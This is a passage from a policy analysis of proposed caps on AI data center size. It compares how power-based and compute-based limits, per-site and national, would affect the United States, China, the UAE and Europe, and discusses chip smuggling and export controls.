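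Of the options for New Carlisle, exempting the site but freezing its capacity at 818,000 H100e, with inspectors and an end date, would probably give Amazon the weakest claim to compensation. It would also keep the chips where inspectors can count them. But the site could continue training large models until the exemption ended. A government that considered such training dangerous would have to order a conversion at once and accept the larger legal risk.

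### Tenants' contracts

If a cap removed half of New Carlisle's capacity, the contract between Anthropic and Amazon would largely determine which of them bore the loss. American contract law often excuses a company from a promise that a new law makes it illegal to keep, and many commercial contracts assign that risk in advance. Amazon might still have to refund payments for capacity it could not provide, or offer space at another site.

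Anthropic would have little prospect of compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned all the steel a manufacturer could produce. A buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel got no compensation, because the government had not taken the contract itself. If a cap regulated Amazon's site, Anthropic would be in a similar position to the steel buyer.

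The effect of each option on a tenant also depends on how the tenant uses the site. Partition would hardly disturb Anthropic's service to users, but downsizing would force Anthropic to find about 405,000 H100e elsewhere while other tenants of oversized sites were also looking for capacity. A law could reduce the damage by letting the surplus chips run until a monitored site below the cap was ready for them, with a fixed deadline to give the owner a reason to find one.

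## Which countries hold the largest sites and how that shapes the choice of baseline

The United States has all five AI sites above 500 MW of IT power and about 90% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks. China's largest tracked site has 221 MW, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. An international cap based on existing sites would therefore restrict American companies first. Other governments would care mostly about how much room the cap left them to grow.

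### Where the tracked sites are

The table covers the 78 sites that, according to Epoch AI's September schedule, should be running at the end of 2026. It uses newer estimates for the five largest sites and for Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia.

| Location | Sites | IT power (MW) | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67 | 14,600 | 90% |
| China | 3 | 606 | 4% |
| Malaysia | 1 | 473 | 3% |
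| Europe | 4 | 255 | 2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 200 | 1% |
| Indonesia and Australia | 2 | 113 | 1% |

These shares overstate the American lead. Epoch AI says its database consists mostly of US sites, though it accepts smaller sites abroad to balance its coverage. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's data as lower bounds because so little information is public. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which counts publicly known sites of 10 MW or more, projects about 2 GW in Europe by the end of 2026, roughly eight times the figure in the table.

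Chip shipments give a less biased picture. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker on average.

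In 2025, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. That dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers, so China's lower share in the new estimate doesn't prove that its share has fallen since then.

New proposals are more spread out geographically. The Uptime Institute found that North America's share of newly proposed data center power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. The American share of chips can still rise during this shift, because today's chips go into buildings that developers planned a year or more ago. If enough of the proposals outside North America are built, a baseline set in 2029 would include large sites in more countries, and more governments would have something to lose from a cap.

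### The largest sites outside the United States

The table lists the six largest foreign sites on the same September schedule, with the newer estimate for Horinger.

| Site | Country | IT power (MW) | H100e | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 473 | – | unknown | unknown |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 | 123,000 | ByteDance (speculative) | ByteDance (speculative) |
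| Stargate UAE | UAE | 200 (due December 2026) | – | G42 | OpenAI |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 | Huawei | unknown |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 169 | 32,000 | Alibaba | Alibaba (likely) |
| Microsoft Narvik | Norway | 92 (due December 2026) | – | Nscale | Microsoft |

DayOne's site in Johor Bahru is more than twice the size of any tracked site in China. It is probably sixth in Epoch AI's world ranking by power, down from fifth before Epoch raised its estimate for Meta's Prometheus campus.

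The estimate for Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site without American-style permits to consult. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to compare the cooling equipment on nearly identical buildings. One zone of the campus had too little cooling for AI servers, so they left it out of the estimate. Four buildings elsewhere had enough for 286 MW. In one image, some of the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning, so at least part of the equipment was running.

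Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then multiplies the capacity by 76%, the share of racks in the area that reportedly hold equipment, and leaves out one building that hasn't opened yet. This gives 170 MW. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei installed chips about four months after selling them, which would mean about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much computing power.

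In talks on a baseline, China could reasonably claim 170 MW for Horinger, 216 MW once the fourth building opens later in December, or 286 MW if the baseline counted cooling capacity.

The Ulanqab site is growing faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects 700 MW and 388,000 H100e there by late 2027. VNET, the operator, says the campus handles training work. The company plans three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has almost the same power as Horinger but only two fifths of the compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) reports that the site uses the H20, a chip Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules.

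Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites, VNET's at Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision has finished what Envision calls the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility. That claim probably depends on what counts as a unit, since no tracked Chinese campus is near the size of the American ones. The AI company DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode (2026). DeepSeek would use the chips to serve users and has no current plan to train on them.

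Stargate UAE, owned by the Abu Dhabi company G42, should grow from 200 MW to 1,000 MW by mid-2028. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Europe's tracked sites are much smaller, and Narvik will be the largest of them. The Start Campus site at Sines in Portugal has only 33 MW. But Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 GW across the continent by 2031, including gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal.

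### Location, owner and user

An agreement could count a site toward the country where it stands, the chip owner's country or the user's country. Stargate UAE would be Emirati by location and owner but American by user. All four European sites in the first table serve American companies (two serve Microsoft, one Google and one OpenAI), so Europe would have no tracked sites if they counted toward the user's country. Emirati companies also use chips in America. Core42 owns 58 MW of computing at Lake Mariner in New York State, and G42 uses that computing.

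Epoch AI does not say who owns or uses the chips at Nusajaya, the largest site outside the United States. A negotiator working from public data could assign the site to a country only by its location.

Location is the most practical basis for inspections, because the host government controls access to the building and the power lines. But a baseline by location misses computing that a country's companies rent abroad. Chinese AI developers have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centers because they could not import them. Since November 19, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year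 or more, if it loses this access completely.

The rule also means the United States already regulates some foreign sites by who uses them. An operator has to know its customers to apply for a license, and a treaty that assigned compute by user would need the same customer records.

### Equal power limits would allow unequal compute

Huawei's 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, while the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 are about 2.5 times as fast. The Colossus 2 chips use only about 40% more power each than the 910C, including the equipment around them. The table shows what a 500 MW site could hold with each site's current chips, and how much power those chips would need to match a 500 MW site using Colossus 2's chips.

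| Site | H100e per MW | H100e at 500 MW | MW needed for 590,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 590,000 | 500 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 560 | 280,000 | 1,050 |
| Huawei Horinger | 480 | 240,000 | 1,230 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 190 | 95,000 | 3,100 |

Ulanqab and Horinger use nearly the same chips, so part of the difference between them is probably estimation error. The gap between either site and Colossus 2 is too large for estimation error to explain.

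A cap in megawatts would therefore favor the United States, and the advantage would grow. Epoch AI projects that the whole Horinger site will have only about 400 H100e per MW by 2028, when its next building is due with newer Huawei chips. Meta's Hyperion campus should have about 2,540. Under equal power limits, an American site could have more than six times the compute of a Chinese one.

A cap measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) would suit China better than a cap on power. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China leads in energy while the G7 countries and their partners dominate in chips, so China could more easily make up for weak chips with extra power. It would still need enough chips, since a site with 590,000 H100e would take about 776,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

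### Support and opposition in the United States

President Trump's administration has supported large sites. It ordered faster federal permits for data centers in 2025 and took xAI's side in the lawsuit over Colossus 2's turbines. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on electricity bills that they blamed on data centers (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI probably didn't decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation is still much more likely than before. A bill would need Trump's signature, and a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

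A high cap would cause direct losses in a few states, because the five sites above 500 MW are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Texas also has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state, so Texas senators would have more reason than most to oppose a low cap.

Local opponents of data centers might not support a facility cap either. Most of them object to higher bills, water use, noise or the loss of farmland near their homes. If a cap made Amazon build three medium-sized campuses instead of one large one, two more towns would have the same complaints. A construction moratorium such as S. 4214 suits these opponents much better. Their alliance with people worried about advanced AI could therefore end once Congress had to choose the size of the cap.

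### China's building plans and the chip controls

Since 2021, China's government has used its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" program to encourage data centers in the west and north, where wind and solar power are plentiful. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the program's national target for 2025 as 300 exaFLOPS, or 3 × 10^20 operations per second, at 32-bit precision. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry now wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, with $532 billion of investment over five years. If the new target refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 10 million H100e.

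*Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives official figures showing that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity almost quadrupled in under two years, to 363 exaFLOPS in August 2026. On the same 16-bit assumption, that is about 367,000 H100e. Horinger and VNET's Ulanqab site would account for over half of this, so the official total is at least plausible.

China also seems to spread its capacity over more projects. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) by the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for nearly 2 GW, or an average of about 23 MW per project. Many of those projects would fit under quite a low cap, even though the city as a whole could have more capacity than Colossus 2.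 The United States would probably insist on a boundary rule that took account of common owners and network links among projects.

The Chinese government faces little domestic pressure to slow down. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), summarizing a CNN report, describes public opposition as "notably absent". Doubts remain about how useful remote sites will be. Local governments that have planned their economies around data centers might resist a cap.

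Chips are the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Nvidia received US licenses in 2026 to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but no chips had shipped when Tom's Hardware published *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. According to the article, the US required buyers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad. The November rule now makes it harder to use that hardware abroad too.

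### A cap at the size of the largest site

None of these governments appears to have taken a position on a facility cap, so the gains and losses described here are inferences from their capacity and plans.

A cap at 1,246 MW, the current size of Colossus 2, would not require any existing site to shrink. The United States would give up planned growth at four sites, worth about $90 billion by mid-2028. China could still build a site more than five times as large as its biggest tracked one, and VNET's planned 700 MW would be well below the cap. The UAE could finish building its 1,000 MW. The cap would not affect Europe for years.

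American negotiators could object that only their own companies would have to stop. But with Huawei's present chips, a site of that power would give China only about 700,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2's compute. To match it, China would need about 1.9 million 910C chips, more than twice the number Huawei had sold by March.

A different version would freeze each country at the size of its own largest site. The United States would then have a limit nearly six times China's in power and 12 times in compute. The Washington Naval Treaty gave Japan three fifths of the American tonnage, and many Japanese officers resented even that. China would almost certainly refuse a ratio far worse than Japan's.

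### An equal lower cap

The only existing sites that exceed a 500 MW cap are in the United States, where they exceed it by a total of 1.9 GW. China would lose only the last 200 MW of VNET's planned expansion, while the UAE would have to halve its plans for Stargate. European governments would give up little now, but the gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal would have to shrink or be split up.

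With a cap of 100 MW, five sites outside the United States would be over the limit, but American owners would still have to make more than 90% of the cuts. China would have to remove about 300 MW, somewhat less than Malaysia. Site for site, the American lead in compute would shrink from 12:1 to about 2:1. A cap measured in H100 equivalents would let China close the remaining gap if it had enough chips.

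China therefore has the most to gain from a low cap. The United States would need a strong reason to accept one, such as a belief that very large sites are dangerous no matter who runs them, or inspections in China that it could not get otherwise. Hughes made a similar concession in 1921 when he offered to scrap American warships, but a president today would have to impose the cuts on private companies.

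Some of the displaced computing might go abroad. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.) finds that investors care more about how quickly a country can connect a data center to power than about energy prices or tax breaks. Europe would attract these projects only if it could connect them quickly.

### National totals

A limit on each country's total compute would also cover any extra sites owners built, but it would make the imbalance between countries much harder to avoid. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 12 million of the world's 16 million H100e, and China probably had around 2 million.

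| Rule for totals | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at end-2025 levels | 12 million H100e | 2 million |
| Naval ratio of 5 to 3, no American cuts | 12 million | 7.2 million |
| Equal totals at China's level | 2 million | 2 million |

A freeze would preserve the American lead and force China to abandon its 2030 target. If that target is 10 million H100e, the naval ratio would let China more than triple its compute but still leave it about a quarter short. Equal totals at China's level would require the United States to give up five sixths of its compute, which no American government is likely to accept.

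A freeze would be worse for the UAE than for China, because Stargate UAE had no capacity at the end of 2025. The Emirati government would want a later baseline date, or would want OpenAI's computing there to count toward the American total. Europe would be held near its present 2 GW, a tenth of what Europe 2031 projects by 2031. The UAE and Europe would both have good reason to prefer a per-site cap.

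Smuggled chips would complicate any count for China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. That range spans nearly as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 has. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports one sign of the smuggling in official statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If a country's limit depended on the chips it declared, China could raise its limit by declaring smuggled chips, but it would have to admit where they came from. An amnesty would probably produce a more accurate baseline than a threat of penalties.

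The United States could also offer chips in exchange for limits. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two options for American policy, a transactional approach to China or strict controls on chips and compute, and considers a middle path more likely. Under a transactional approach, Washington could relax export rules for Chinese sites that accepted the cap and admitted inspectors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029, and could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centers. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would more than double China's end-2025 total. But Washington would give up much of its lead, and Beijing, which has been steering its companies away from Nvidia, might not want to depend on chips that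 a later president could cut off.
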